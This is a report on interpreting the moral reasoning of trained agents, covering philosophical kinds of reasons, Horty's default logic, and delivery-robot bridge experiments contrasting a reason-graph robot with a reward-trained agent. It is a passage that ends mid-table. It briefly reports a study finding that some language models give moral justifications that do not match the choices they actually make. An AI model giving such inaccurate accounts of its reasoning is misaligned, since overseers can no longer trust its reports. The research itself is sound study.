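# Interpreting the moral reasoning that artificial agents learn

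## Moral reasons, trained agents and the question of what was learned

Many machines, including delivery robots, driving systems and chatbots, now learn how to act through training instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote for every case. Some of this behaviour matters morally, because the machine may help a person, harm one or leave one in danger. Interpreting such an agent's moral reasoning means working out which facts about a situation affect its decisions, which actions those facts count for or against, and which facts prevail when they conflict. The notion of a reason comes from moral philosophy, while the agents and most of the tools come from machine learning.

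*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example a simplified world in which a delivery robot has to carry a parcel over a narrow bridge between two shores, while people wander about and sometimes fall into the water. Two robots in this world could each come upon a person drowning beside the bridge, stop, and pull the person out. The rescues would look the same to an onlooker, even if one robot stopped because someone was drowning and the other because stopping at that spot had earned a reward in training.

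An experimenter could test whether a robot responds to the drowning person or to the place by moving the person downstream. A robot that tracks the place would roll past the person, and would still stop at the usual spot when nobody was drowning. Such tests help, but each one rules out only the explanations that the experimenter thought of. A robot that passes the test might be responding to splashing, or to anything person-sized and off the path. An agent's training history does not settle what it learned either. Suppose that rewards taught a robot to stop for drowning people wherever they are. "It was rewarded for stopping" then correctly explains how the behaviour arose, but leaves open which fact the robot responds to now. People, too, learn to help partly because others praise them for it.

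### Kinds of reason

Philosophers use the word "reason" for several things that can occur separately in the robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) begins by distinguishing normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations in light of which someone acts. The two can coincide. A finance minister may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to tax them. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a reason for her, as minister, to do so.

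The entry adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action without necessarily favouring it or having moved the agent. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. No normative reason supports the killing. Her supposed infidelity moves him to act, while the fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing.

The fact that a person is drowning is a morally relevant fact, meaning a feature of the situation that can serve as a reason, and it gives both robots a normative reason to stop, whatever goes on inside them. Whether either robot has a motivating reason is much less clear. On many accounts, an agent acts for a reason only if it believes the relevant fact and takes it to count in favour of the action, and it is contentious to say that a parcel robot does this. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making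 in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, grants that artificial agents have no genuine motives in the human sense. We can still look for explanatory reasons by asking which facts about the scene make a difference to what a robot does, and why, without deciding whether it has beliefs. Most of the technical work on extracting reasons addresses a question of this kind, even when it is written in the language of motives.

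Reasons can also conflict. A pro tanto reason has some force, but other reasons can outweigh it. That a joke is funny is a pro tanto reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a pro tanto reason to keep quiet. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, but its being funny still counts in favour of telling it. The conflict is more serious in the bridge example, where a second person may be blocking the way to the one in the water, so that a robot hurrying to the rescue risks knocking the second person in. To predict what the robot does here, one needs to know both which facts it takes into account and which of them outweigh others. This report therefore uses the term "reason structure" for an organised account of an agent's reasons and how they relate to each other.

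The metaphor of weight has limits that matter for anyone trying to draw such a structure. Two reasons for the same act do not always make a stronger case than either alone, and the force of a reason can change with context. Some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons, such as that an act would take an innocent life, silence competing considerations instead of outweighing them. If they are right, a table with one fixed number beside each fact could misdescribe even a good moral reasoner.

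Philosophers often separate objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the agent believes. If fog hides a swimmer from a robot's camera, the robot still has an objective reason to stop, but its failure to stop is little evidence of how it would treat a swimmer it had detected. An experimenter who overlooks this distinction will mistake a fault in the agent's perception for a fault in its reasons.

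### Conformity and acting for a reason

The contrast between the robots goes back to a well-known example in Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). A prudent tradesman charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He serves his customers honestly, but his own advantage required it, and Kant concludes that he acted neither from duty nor from any liking for them. Velleman, a philosopher who writes on Kant, sharpens the case by comparing two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract customers, while the other would prefer to cheat and refrains solely because cheating is forbidden. Both act in conformity with duty, but only the second acts from duty.

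Kant's reason for caring why a shopkeeper gives correct change is partly practical. If people act rightly for some reason other than morality, their conformity to the moral law is "only very contingent and uncertain", because a principle that happens to yield right actions now will yield wrong ones when circumstances change. A self-interested shopkeeper is honest only while honesty is profitable. One can accept this point without accepting the rest of Kant's ethics, which is demanding. He denies moral worth even to people who help others because they enjoy doing so. Several present-day philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, hold instead that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.

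Responding to the right fact does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Markovits in which someone runs into a burning house to save a child, expecting praise and a reward. The rescuer is moved by the fact that the child can be helped to escape, and in a sense acts for that reason. But the child's life plays no part in why that fact matters to the rescuer. The robot that learned from rewards to save drowning people everywhere seems rather like this rescuer, except that nobody has shown that it expects anything. How much the resemblance matters depends on what acting for a reason requires. Philosophers dispute this, and the report returns to it near the end.

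Kant also thought that even the strictest self-examination cannot get people "completely behind the secret springs of action", because hidden self-love may always have been the real motive. Researchers who study machines have advantages that Kant lacked. They can run the same agent through the same scene a thousand times with one fact altered, record every number inside it, and change some of those numbers to see what happens. It is an open question how much these methods reveal about why the agent acts as it does.

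### How training produces behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward and punishment. At each step the agent is in some state (its own position, the parcel's destination, the whereabouts of other people), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The learned mapping from situations to actions is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

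An invented example shows how this affects a rescue. Delivery earns 10 points and ends the run, a rescue earns 3, and γ is 0.9. If the robot starts four steps from its destination, going straight there is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. Reaching the swimmer on the second step and delivering on the eighth is worth 3 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 6.73, so the best policy rescues the swimmer. If the robot starts one step from its destination and the detour still adds four steps, delivering at once is worth 9 and rescuing first is worth about 8.33. The best policy then leaves the swimmer to drown, although only the robot's distance from its destination has changed. Dargasz would count this as a lack of moral robustness, her term for the guarantee that a morally insignificant change in circumstances makes no morally significant difference to what the agent does.

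An engineer can fix this fault by raising the rescue reward to 4, which makes the robot rescue from both positions. In these scenes it then chooses as an agent that always puts a life before a parcel would, although its policy still results from trading one off against the other. Baum and colleagues object to moral rewards partly on this ground. The method assumes that the moral quality of actions can be quantified, and the resulting agent cannot explicitly justify what it does. Their alternative gives the agent a separate set of reasons, written in a logic whose rules allow exceptions, and uses them to filter the agent's actions before it chooses.

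A language model is a large neural network that starts with a different task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises answers using written principles, and its own comparisons of answers replace much of the human feedback. Many recent models also learn, again through rewards, to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The notion of a policy applies to all these models. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a function from an agent's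 internal state to its next action, where a language model's internal state includes the conversation so far.

The same paper describes a "flattening problem", in which most current designs compress the pursuit of a goal, the moral limits on that pursuit and the trade-offs between them into one opaque policy. Training on written principles does not solve this, because a principle in the training material may not have become a working part of the network. Finding out whether it has requires reconstructing the agent's reasons afterwards.

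Some of the tools for interpreting what an agent has learned work on the neural network itself. A neural network consists of many simple units, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A feature is a property of the input that some pattern of activations represents, for example that a passage describes someone in danger. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. Steering tests more directly whether the network uses the information. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations and observes whether the output changes.

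### Fidelity and moral adequacy

Suppose one of these methods yields a reason structure for a robot in which a drowning person is a reason to stop and outranks the parcel. We can ask three separate questions about this structure. The first is what it contains, and whether the method found that content or the researcher supplied the categories. The second is how well it matches what produces the robot's decisions, which is its fidelity. The third is how good its reasons are as moral reasons, which is their moral adequacy.

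An extracted structure can be morally adequate without being faithful to the agent, or the reverse. If we attribute "a person is drowning, so stop" to the robot that tracks the place, the structure is morally adequate but false of the robot. "At this square, stop" would be faithful but contains no moral reason. Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an action internally justified if the reasons that the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that there are favour it. An extracted structure is a claim about the reasons that the agent has, so we must establish that it is faithful before we can learn anything about the agent from its moral quality.

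Published studies of language models tend to address either fidelity or adequacy. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares what 13 models wrote about moral dilemmas with the actions they chose, and finds that some models gave justifications from a high stage of moral development for choices from a low one. This is a problem of fidelity, because the stated justifications cannot fully explain the choices. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), addresses adequacy by testing whether models identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them sensibly and notice when information is missing. When those features were mixed with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. A model could fail that test and still report its own reasons accurately.

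Evidence for a reason structure comes from four sources. An agent's choices across many varied situations show which facts affect what it does, though different reasons can lead to the same choices. A language model's written reasoning states considerations explicitly, but *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of how models reason about moral questions, describes even their intermediate thinking as only "partially transparent". An agent's internal activity is closer to the mechanism behind its choices but needs more interpretation. The simplest source is a store of reasons that engineers built into the agent, because anyone who knows the notation can read the rules and their order of priority directly.

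## How a set of moral reasons is written as a graph and learned from corrections

Baum and colleagues write their robot's store of reasons in a logic that the philosopher John Horty presented in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and developed at length in a 2012 book of the same name. In ordinary deductive logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced, works with rules that have exceptions. Horty illustrates it in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* with a bird called Tweety. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that it can fly. Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion because the rule about penguins is stronger than the rule about birds, and moral rules seem to work in much the same way.

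### Facts, rules and priorities

Horty writes a default theory as ⟨W, D, <⟩. W holds the background facts. D holds default rules of the form X → Y, each of which supports the conclusion Y when the premise X holds, but can lose to another rule. The priority order < ranks the rules without using numbers, and δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ is stronger than rule δ. The order is strict, so two rules can never outrank each other, and partial, so some pairs may have no ranking. D and < together make up the robot's reason theory, which it carries from scene to scene, while W changes with what the robot observes.

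To find out what such a theory recommends, one looks at sets of rules that an agent might act on together. Horty calls any set S of rules from D a scenario. Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) are the premise and conclusion of a rule, Conc(S) collects the conclusions of all the rules in S, and ⊢ means "logically implies". Relative to a scenario, a rule δ can be:

- triggered, if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of S: W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)
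- conflicted, if the facts and the conclusions of S rule out its conclusion: W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)
- defeated, if some triggered rule δ′ outranks it and supports something incompatible: δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)
- binding, if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario S is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so that S = Binding(S). Horty adds a condition against circular support, because a rule such as A → A could otherwise be binding because of its own conclusion. Such circularity cannot arise in the robot's theory, since the premises of its rules are always observed facts and the conclusions are always actions.

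Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered rule, whether or not that rule turns out to be binding. A pro tanto reason therefore remains a reason even when another reason overrides it.

### The bridge dilemma worked out

The robot on the bridge needs two rules. Rule δ₁, Bridge → Wait, makes a person on the bridge a reason to wait. Rule δ₂, Drowning → Rescue, makes a drowning person a reason to rescue. If only one of these facts holds, only its rule is triggered and the robot follows that rule. If both hold and the robot can do both things, perhaps because it can reach the drowning person from the bank, both rules bind. The dilemma arises when the robot must cross the occupied bridge to reach the drowning person. W then contains Bridge, Drowning and ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue), where the last formula means that the robot cannot do both.

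Two rules make four scenarios. The table lists the binding rules in each, without a priority and then with δ₁ < δ₂.

| Scenario S | Binding rules, no priority | Binding rules, δ₁ < δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no rules) | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, so S is proper | none |
| {δ₂} | δ₂, so S is proper | δ₂, so S is proper |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | none | none |

In the column without a priority, if S contains δ₁, then its conclusion Wait and W together imply ¬Rescue, so δ₂ is conflicted and {δ₁} contains exactly its binding rules. The same holds for {δ₂}, so the theory has two proper scenarios and gives no basis for choosing between them. With δ₁ < δ₂, δ₂ defeats δ₁ in every scenario, because Drowning always triggers δ₂ and Rescue excludes Wait. Only {δ₂} is then proper, so the robot has to attempt the rescue.

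The theory's graph has four nodes, with Bridge and Drowning at the bottom and Wait and Rescue above them. One arrow runs from Bridge to Wait and another from Drowning to Rescue. A line between Wait and Rescue shows that they exclude each other in this scene, and the inequality δ₁ < δ₂ beside the arrows gives the priority between the two reasons. Without the inequality, the graph describes an agent with the same two reasons but no settled answer to the dilemma.

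Richmond Thomason's review of *Reasons as Defaults* describes two answers that Horty works out to what an agent ought to do when it has two proper scenarios. On the credulous answer, an obligation needs the support of only one scenario, so the robot ought to wait and also ought to rescue, and it faces a real moral conflict. On the sceptical answer, an obligation needs the support of every scenario, so the robot ought to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues adopt the sceptical answer and have the robot pick a proper scenario at random, which meets this obligation whichever scenario it picks.

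The robot's reason for this obligation is hard to identify, because each scenario supports it through a different fact. Horty calls such results floating conclusions and doubts that we should always accept them. In one of his examples, your brother says that he will inherit Father's money and you will inherit Mother's, while your sister says that she will inherit Mother's and you will inherit Father's. Either way, you inherit half a million dollars. But they contradict each other and may both be wrong, so it would be rash to spend money in expectation of the inheritance.

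The scenario that the robot picks then restricts its moves. For every kind of action and every state, Baum and colleagues assume a list of first steps that could begin that action. In their dilemma, rescuing has to begin with a step down, towards the swimmer. Waiting allows the robot to stand idle, move left, right or up, or use its pulling-out action. The program detects that the two obligations exclude each other because their lists have no step in common. If the robot has settled on waiting, the filter, called a shield, removes the step down, and the ordinary policy chooses among the rest. The reason theory thus explains why the robot did not step down, but not why it moved left instead of standing still. The engineers also supply the lists, so what "Rescue" refers to in the graph depends on what they put in those lists.

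### Learning from a moral judge

The robot begins with no rules and no priorities. The algorithm of Baum and colleagues fills in both by repeating the same steps:

1. The robot observes the state and its morally relevant facts, and adds to W which obligations exclude each other.
2. It computes the proper scenarios, picks one of them at random (call it S*), builds the shield and acts.
3. If the action violated an obligation, the moral judge returns a pair (φ, X), meaning that the robot should have done φ for the reason X. Otherwise the judge returns nothing.
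4. The robot adds the rule X → φ to D, unless D already contains it.
5. It ranks this rule above every rule in S*.

Suppose the robot first meets a drowning person. It has no rules, so its only scenario is the empty one, the shield blocks nothing, and the robot carries on with its parcel. The judge returns (Rescue, Drowning) and the robot gains δ₂. Because S* was empty, there is no other rule to rank it against. A later collision on the bridge adds δ₁ in the same way. When the dilemma first comes up, the robot has both rules but no priority between them. If it picks {δ₁} and waits, the judge again returns (Rescue, Drowning), and the only change is the new priority δ₁ < δ₂. Dargasz has since shown in simulation that a robot can acquire a working reason theory from corrections of this kind.

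The judge corrects the robot only after a mistake, so a robot that happens to pick {δ₂} gets no feedback. There is a one in eight chance that it picks {δ₂} in all of its first three dilemmas. Its record would then be perfect even though its theory contained no priority. Only someone who read the theory, rather than just watching the robot, would know that it had an even chance of choosing wrongly in the fourth dilemma.

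Learning from a judge also spares the robot from having to learn default rules from evidence, because the judge names the rules and the robot takes them on trust. Thomason points out that we have no good account of how an agent could learn such rules from evidence, since a case that goes against a rule may refute it or may be one of its exceptions.

### Precedents and contradictory corrections

The update is based on *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty. In a keynote abstract in the proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), Horty describes their joint approach as a generalisation of ideas from legal theory and from research on AI and law. In the legal version, known as the reason model, a case consists of the facts, the side that won and the reason the court gave. Each fact favours either the plaintiff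 or the defendant, and a reason is a set of facts that favour the same side. A decision reveals a priority, because the court's reason must outrank every reason for the losing side present in the case. Canavotto defines this priority exactly in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*. If a court decided the facts X because of the reason R, then V outranks U, written U < V, for every losing-side reason U contained in X and every winning-side reason V that contains R.

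In the robot's algorithm, the moral judge takes the place of the court. The court's reason outranks only reasons for the other side, but step 5 ranks the judge's reason above every rule that the robot had followed, including rules compatible with it. This can create priorities that nobody asserted. Suppose the robot has only δ₁ and encounters a person on the bridge and a swimmer within arm's reach of the bank. It could both wait and pull the swimmer out, but it only waits. The judge returns (Rescue, Drowning), and the algorithm records δ₁ < δ₂, although the two rules did not conflict. If the judge thinks the robot should wait when it cannot do both, the next correction will add δ₂ < δ₁, and the order will be inconsistent even though the judge was consistent. Ranking the new rule only above rules that exclude its action in that state would prevent this.

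Contradictions could also come from people who disagree. Suppose one judge has taught the robot δ₁ < δ₂, and in the next dilemma another judge objects that it should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The robot had followed {δ₂}, so the algorithm adds δ₂ < δ₁. Under Horty's definitions, each rule now defeats the other in every scenario, so neither binds and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The shield then blocks nothing. The robot has no obligation towards the person drowning or the person on the bridge, and it may push the second person into the water on its way to deliver the parcel.

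Later corrections cannot repair this because S* is now empty whenever the dilemma occurs, so step 5 adds nothing, and no step removes a priority. The robot still behaves well in scenes with only one of the two facts, which would make the fault easy to miss. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. For a first implementation, they planned to use an automatic judge that works from a hand-written reason theory.

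Courts' records are rarely consistent, and Canavotto proposes a way for courts to follow precedent even so. Suppose a case has the facts p₁ and p₂ for the plaintiff and d₁ for the defendant, and a court decides for the plaintiff because of p₁. This ranks {p₁} above {d₁}. It also ranks {p₁, p₂} above {d₁}, since in the model, adding reasons for one side never weakens that side. A second court considers p₁, d₁ and d₂ and decides for the defendant because of d₁, which ranks {d₁} above {p₁}. The record now contradicts itself. If later courts had to keep the whole record consistent, no decision would be permitted. Following a suggestion of Horty's, Canavotto requires only that they introduce no new contradictions. In a third case with all four facts, a court may not decide for the defendant because of d₁ alone, since this would rank {d₁} above {p₁, p₂} and so contradict the first case in a new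 way. It may decide for the defendant because of d₁ and d₂ together. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted and that a court never faces contradictory requirements.

Applied to the robot, this test would have caught the second judge's correction before it entered the order. But it also lets whoever corrects the robot first set the priority, even if that person is wrong. Courts have their own reasons for respecting precedent, but it is less clear that a robot's priorities should depend on which teacher corrected it first.

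The legal model may have more to offer here, because Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* uses hierarchies in which intermediate factors lie between the basic facts and the issue the court must decide. A robot would need something similar if it had to infer that a person is drowning from more basic facts, such as that the person is in the water and has stopped moving.

### Reading off the reasons for a single verdict

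Some agents represent a moral principle as one logical formula instead of a set of ranked rules, so explaining a verdict requires computing which parts of the formula account for it. Lindner and Möllney do this in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* for HERA, a software library for ethical reasoning in robots. In their main example, a runaway trolley will kill person 1 unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would divert it onto another track, where it would kill person 2. HERA's do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes no bad consequences. The principle forbids pulling the lever and permits refraining, because in HERA's model refraining never causes anything.

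Lindner and Möllney define three kinds of reason for such a verdict. A sufficient reason is a minimal combination of true conditions that guarantees the verdict. For example, one sufficient reason why refraining is permissible is that it does not cause person 1's death and person 2's survival is not bad. A necessary reason is a minimal condition whose falsity would have reversed the verdict, such as the condition that refraining does not cause person 1's death. The third kind, a necessary part of a sufficient reason, adapts J. L. Mackie's account of causes and often gives the most natural explanation. In this case, the explanation is "refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1", which leaves out person 2's survival.

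This third kind is missing when a verdict has more support than it needs. If pulling the lever would kill both people, each death is enough to forbid it, but neither is necessary, because the other would forbid it anyway. The computation is also slow. Explaining even the small trolley case under the principle of double effect, which is more complex, took several minutes on a desktop computer.

One could apply the same method to the bridge theory by writing out that the robot must wait when someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning whose rescue would exclude waiting. In a scene where only the bridge is occupied, "nobody is drowning" would then be part of a sufficient reason for waiting. But it is only the absence of a stronger reason to do something else, and does not itself count in favour of waiting. Horty's theory makes this distinction, since only Bridge is the premise of a triggered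 rule.

Neither method explains why a fact counts as a reason. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say that we explain why an action is right by citing reasons, but need a substantive moral theory, such as a utilitarian or Kantian one, to explain why those facts are reasons. Lindner and Möllney themselves doubt that principles always supply the right kind of reason. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. The explanation "I visit you because doing so does not cause harm" may be correct under the principle, but the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares.

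### What a fixed order cannot express

Defeat compares rules one pair at a time, so under a fixed order, weaker reasons can't combine to outweigh a stronger one. Graff (2023), in *A Numeric Default Reasoning System as a Framework for Ethical AI*, imagines a promise that I should keep if doing so disappoints only friend A or only friend B, but not if it disappoints both. In Horty's logic, a promise rule that outranks each friend's rule defeats them all, however many friends we add. Graff warns that a machine built this way would cause major harms, because a duty that outweighs each of many harms would also outweigh all of them together. An engineer could add a special rule for disappointing both friends and rank it above the promise. But ten separate facts have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own place in the order.

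Graff's fix is to give propositions and rules numerical strengths, so that reasons can add up. Numbers can also represent facts that change the strength of other reasons. For example, the fact that someone is a close friend need not favour any particular action, but it makes their suffering count for more against every competing reason. A priority order can express this only by listing each comparison separately. However, numbers bring back the quantified morality that Baum and colleagues wanted to avoid. Knoks and Slavkovik likewise expect reasons to be more than numbers that can always be added up, since reasons come in different kinds. Unlike a single moral reward, a numerical reason theory does at least list each contribution separately before summing them. It still needs a source for its numbers, such as estimates from an agent's choices.

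Priorities can also depend on context. Suppose the swimmer is wearing a life jacket and the person on the bridge is not. A sensible judge who earlier told the robot to rescue might now tell it to wait. Because a correction names only an obligation and the reason for it, the algorithm would record both δ₂ < δ₁ and δ₁ < δ₂. The judge's corrections would then do the same damage as those of two judges who disagreed.

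Horty lets an agent reason about priorities as it reasons about anything else. A rule can have a statement such as δ₁ < δ₂ as its conclusion. For the bridge we could add three rules. Rule δ₃ has the conclusion δ₁ < δ₂ in every scene, δ₄ has the conclusion δ₂ < δ₁ if the swimmer has a life jacket, and δ₅ has the conclusion δ₃ < δ₄, so that the exception takes priority over the general rule. Each scenario S now generates its own order, made up of the priorities that follow from W ∪ Conc(S). S is proper if it contains exactly the rules that bind under that order. Without a life jacket, the only proper scenario is {δ₂, δ₃, δ₅}, and the robot rescues the swimmer. With one, it is {δ₁, δ₄, δ₅}, and the robot waits. The algorithm of Baum and colleagues could not learn δ₄, however, because the judge would have to give a reason for the priority as well as for the action.

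Horty also allows rules to remove other rules from consideration. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school and has promised to consider only the son's interests. Normally, Colin would have a reason against the private school because choosing it would undermine public education. The promise excludes this reason rather than outweighing it, so the corresponding rule is no longer triggered. This is one way to represent moral reasons that silence others.

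Several philosophers think that excluding a reason is just giving it the lowest degree of priority. Horty replies with a case in which a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. If the colonel's order worked by lowering the priority of the major's command below some threshold, the captain's weaker command would also fall below it. But the soldier should now obey the captain.

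Probabilities are harder to include. In the robot's theory a fact either holds or does not, and Thomason stresses that default rules are not probabilities, "even very high probabilities". Suppose a rescue has a 5 per cent chance of success, crossing the bridge has a 90 per cent chance of knocking the other person in, and everyone left in the water drowns. Attempting the rescue then leads to 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85 deaths on average, compared with one if the robot waits, but a robot with the fixed priority δ₁ < δ₂ still attempts it.

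Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the reason-based approach, and considers using expected outcomes to set the priorities among reasons. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, also propose combining probabilistic reasoning with explicit moral principles. But if expected outcomes determined every priority, the order would only record the results of a calculation about consequences, and the robot's theory would again depend on assigning numbers to what happens to people.

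## Agents built with a reason graph: the bridge experiments

Dargasz built the robot that Baum and colleagues had proposed and tested it in a simulated version of the bridge world. The robot consults its reason theory at every step, so researchers don't have to infer from its behaviour which rules it follows. Her experiments can therefore examine how far a correct graph of reasons guarantees correct conduct, which is hard to study in other agents.

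### The grid world and its networks

The main experiment takes place on a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge, and the robot has to deliver its parcel to a square on the lower shore. One person crosses the bridge. Another walks along the lower shore, reaches a dangerous square and falls into the water. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, that person always falls in too. Anyone left in the water drowns after 15 time steps, but the robot cannot see how much time remains.

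A reason theory tells the robot that it ought to rescue someone, but the robot also has to know which moves count as a rescue. Baum and colleagues assumed ready-made lists of such moves. Dargasz instead trained three neural networks separately:

- The delivery network learned to reach the destination, over 3,000 episodes. An episode is one run through the simulation from a starting position.
- The rescue network learned to get everyone out of the water as fast as possible, also over 3,000 episodes.
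- The safety network learned to estimate the risk that a move would push someone off the bridge, from 30,000 single steps taken from random positions. The program treats a move as unsafe if its estimate is above 0.8.

The program uses these networks differently depending on the kind of obligation. Dargasz distinguishes moral goals, such as rescuing a person, from moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge. In her version of rule δ₁, this constraint replaces the obligation to wait. When only the constraint applies, the delivery network still selects the robot's moves, but the program blocks unsafe ones. When the robot ought to rescue someone, the rescue network selects the move instead, and only that move counts as fulfilling the obligation. If the safety network rates that move as unsafe, the program detects a conflict between the two obligations.

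After training the networks, Dargasz ran the robot for 100 episodes while a moral judge monitored it. The judge was a small program that already contained both rules and the priority δ₁ < δ₂, which puts rescuing first. By the end, the robot had the same rules and priority.

A display beside the grid draws the robot's reason theory as a graph. It circles in red the facts that currently hold and the obligations that the robot treats as binding, and circles the rest in blue. Dargasz compared the finished graph with the judge's rules and then tested the robot in three scenes. Next to a person on the bridge, the display marked the obligation not to push, and the robot waited a step for the person to move on. With someone in the water and nobody on the bridge, it marked the obligation to rescue, and the robot set off. In the dilemma, it marked only the obligation to rescue, and the robot went ahead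 despite the person in its way.

The design of such a robot partly settles whether its reason graph faithfully explains its conduct. The program derives an obligation from the stored rules and then gives a network control or blocks moves accordingly, so the graph helps produce the conduct. The match between the learned rules and the judge's shows that the learning algorithm works, but little else, because the rules could only have come from the judge.

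### A thousand episodes

Dargasz tested the trained robot over 1,000 episodes, and it delivered the parcel in every one. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot rescued someone in each of them. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and the program detected a conflict between the two obligations in 44 cases.

The equal totals suggest that the pushes were not accidents. A robot that has learned δ₁ < δ₂ should push someone only when its route to a drowning person requires it, and Dargasz concludes that this is what happened. The totals alone cannot prove it, since the 44 pushes and 44 conflicts could have occurred in different episodes.

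The safety network's risk estimates close most of this gap. Dargasz lists the states in which the estimate for some move exceeds the threshold, and each of these moves is a step onto a bridge square where someone is standing. Most of their estimates are close to 1, while those for the other moves in the same states are all below 0.07. The program would therefore have blocked a step into a person when only the constraint applied, so the priority for rescue best explains the pushes. A few of the estimates above the threshold are close to it, the lowest being 0.81. The list also seems to omit a step up from the middle of the bridge onto an occupied square, though a robot heading for the lower shore would seldom take that step.

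The robot also rescued the people it had pushed, so the pushes killed no one in this setting. They were unnecessary, though, because the robot had 15 time steps before anyone drowned and could have let the person on the bridge move on and still arrived in time.

### An agent trained on rewards alone

An agent without any reason theory did exactly that. Dargasz trained it with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines separate rewards for delivering the parcel, rescuing people and not pushing anyone into a single reward:

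R = R_delivery + w × (R_rescue + R_push)

R_push is negative when the agent pushes someone. The method computes the smallest weight w for which the best policy always scores as high as possible on the two moral rewards. If every episode begins in the standard starting position, a weight of 0.53 is enough. If the agent can start anywhere, the minimum rises to 3.56, because the agent may be about to deliver the parcel when it has to turn back for a rescue. As with the robot one step from its destination, the solution is to make rescuing worth more. Dargasz writes that she trained the agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the minimum she reports, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.

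After 30,000 episodes of training, the agent delivered the parcel in all 1,000 test episodes. Someone ended up in the water in 874 of them, and the agent carried out a rescue each time without pushing anyone. Its outcomes were clearly better than those of the robot with the graph.

The robot without the graph avoided pushing people by waiting until the bridge was clear. A push reduced its reward far more than a short delay did. It could not see the drowning timer either, but it had in effect learned in training that people stay afloat long enough for it to wait. It had also learned where the person on the shore would fall in, so it went there early to wait. The robot with the graph responded only once someone was in the water, and it often delivered its parcel, which ended the episode, before the person fell. Its perfect record in 631 episodes therefore does not count people who would have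 fallen in soon after the delivery.

Dargasz regards both habits of the reward-trained agent as overfitting, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training environment that do not hold elsewhere. Real people do not all drown after a fixed time, and a robot that waits at one spot on a river is of little use to someone who falls in at another. She assumes that the judge has no information about how long people stay afloat, so the priority it teaches cannot depend on this. Her objection applies more to this particular agent than to rewards in general. Dargasz acknowledges that one could train an agent on many maps with different drowning times, but the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues works only where each action has a single possible outcome.

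The method also scales poorly. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people walking around, calculating the weight took longer than the two-hour limit. Dargasz could still train the robot with the graph on this map. Rescues succeeded in 568 of the 577 episodes that needed one, and there were again as many pushes as conflicts, 40 of each.

But the reward-trained agent's better conduct is harder to interpret. An observer watching it wait beside the bridge cannot tell whether it ranks not pushing above rescuing, or ranks rescuing first and has found there is time for both.

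### Random drowning times

Dargasz next put the robot with the graph, without retraining it, into a partly random world. A collision on the bridge now pushed the person off with a probability of 0.5, and a person in the water had a fixed probability of drowning at each time step. Every episode began in the dilemma, so the program detected a conflict in all 1,000 episodes of each run.

| Probability of drowning per step | Rescues | Pushes |
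|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

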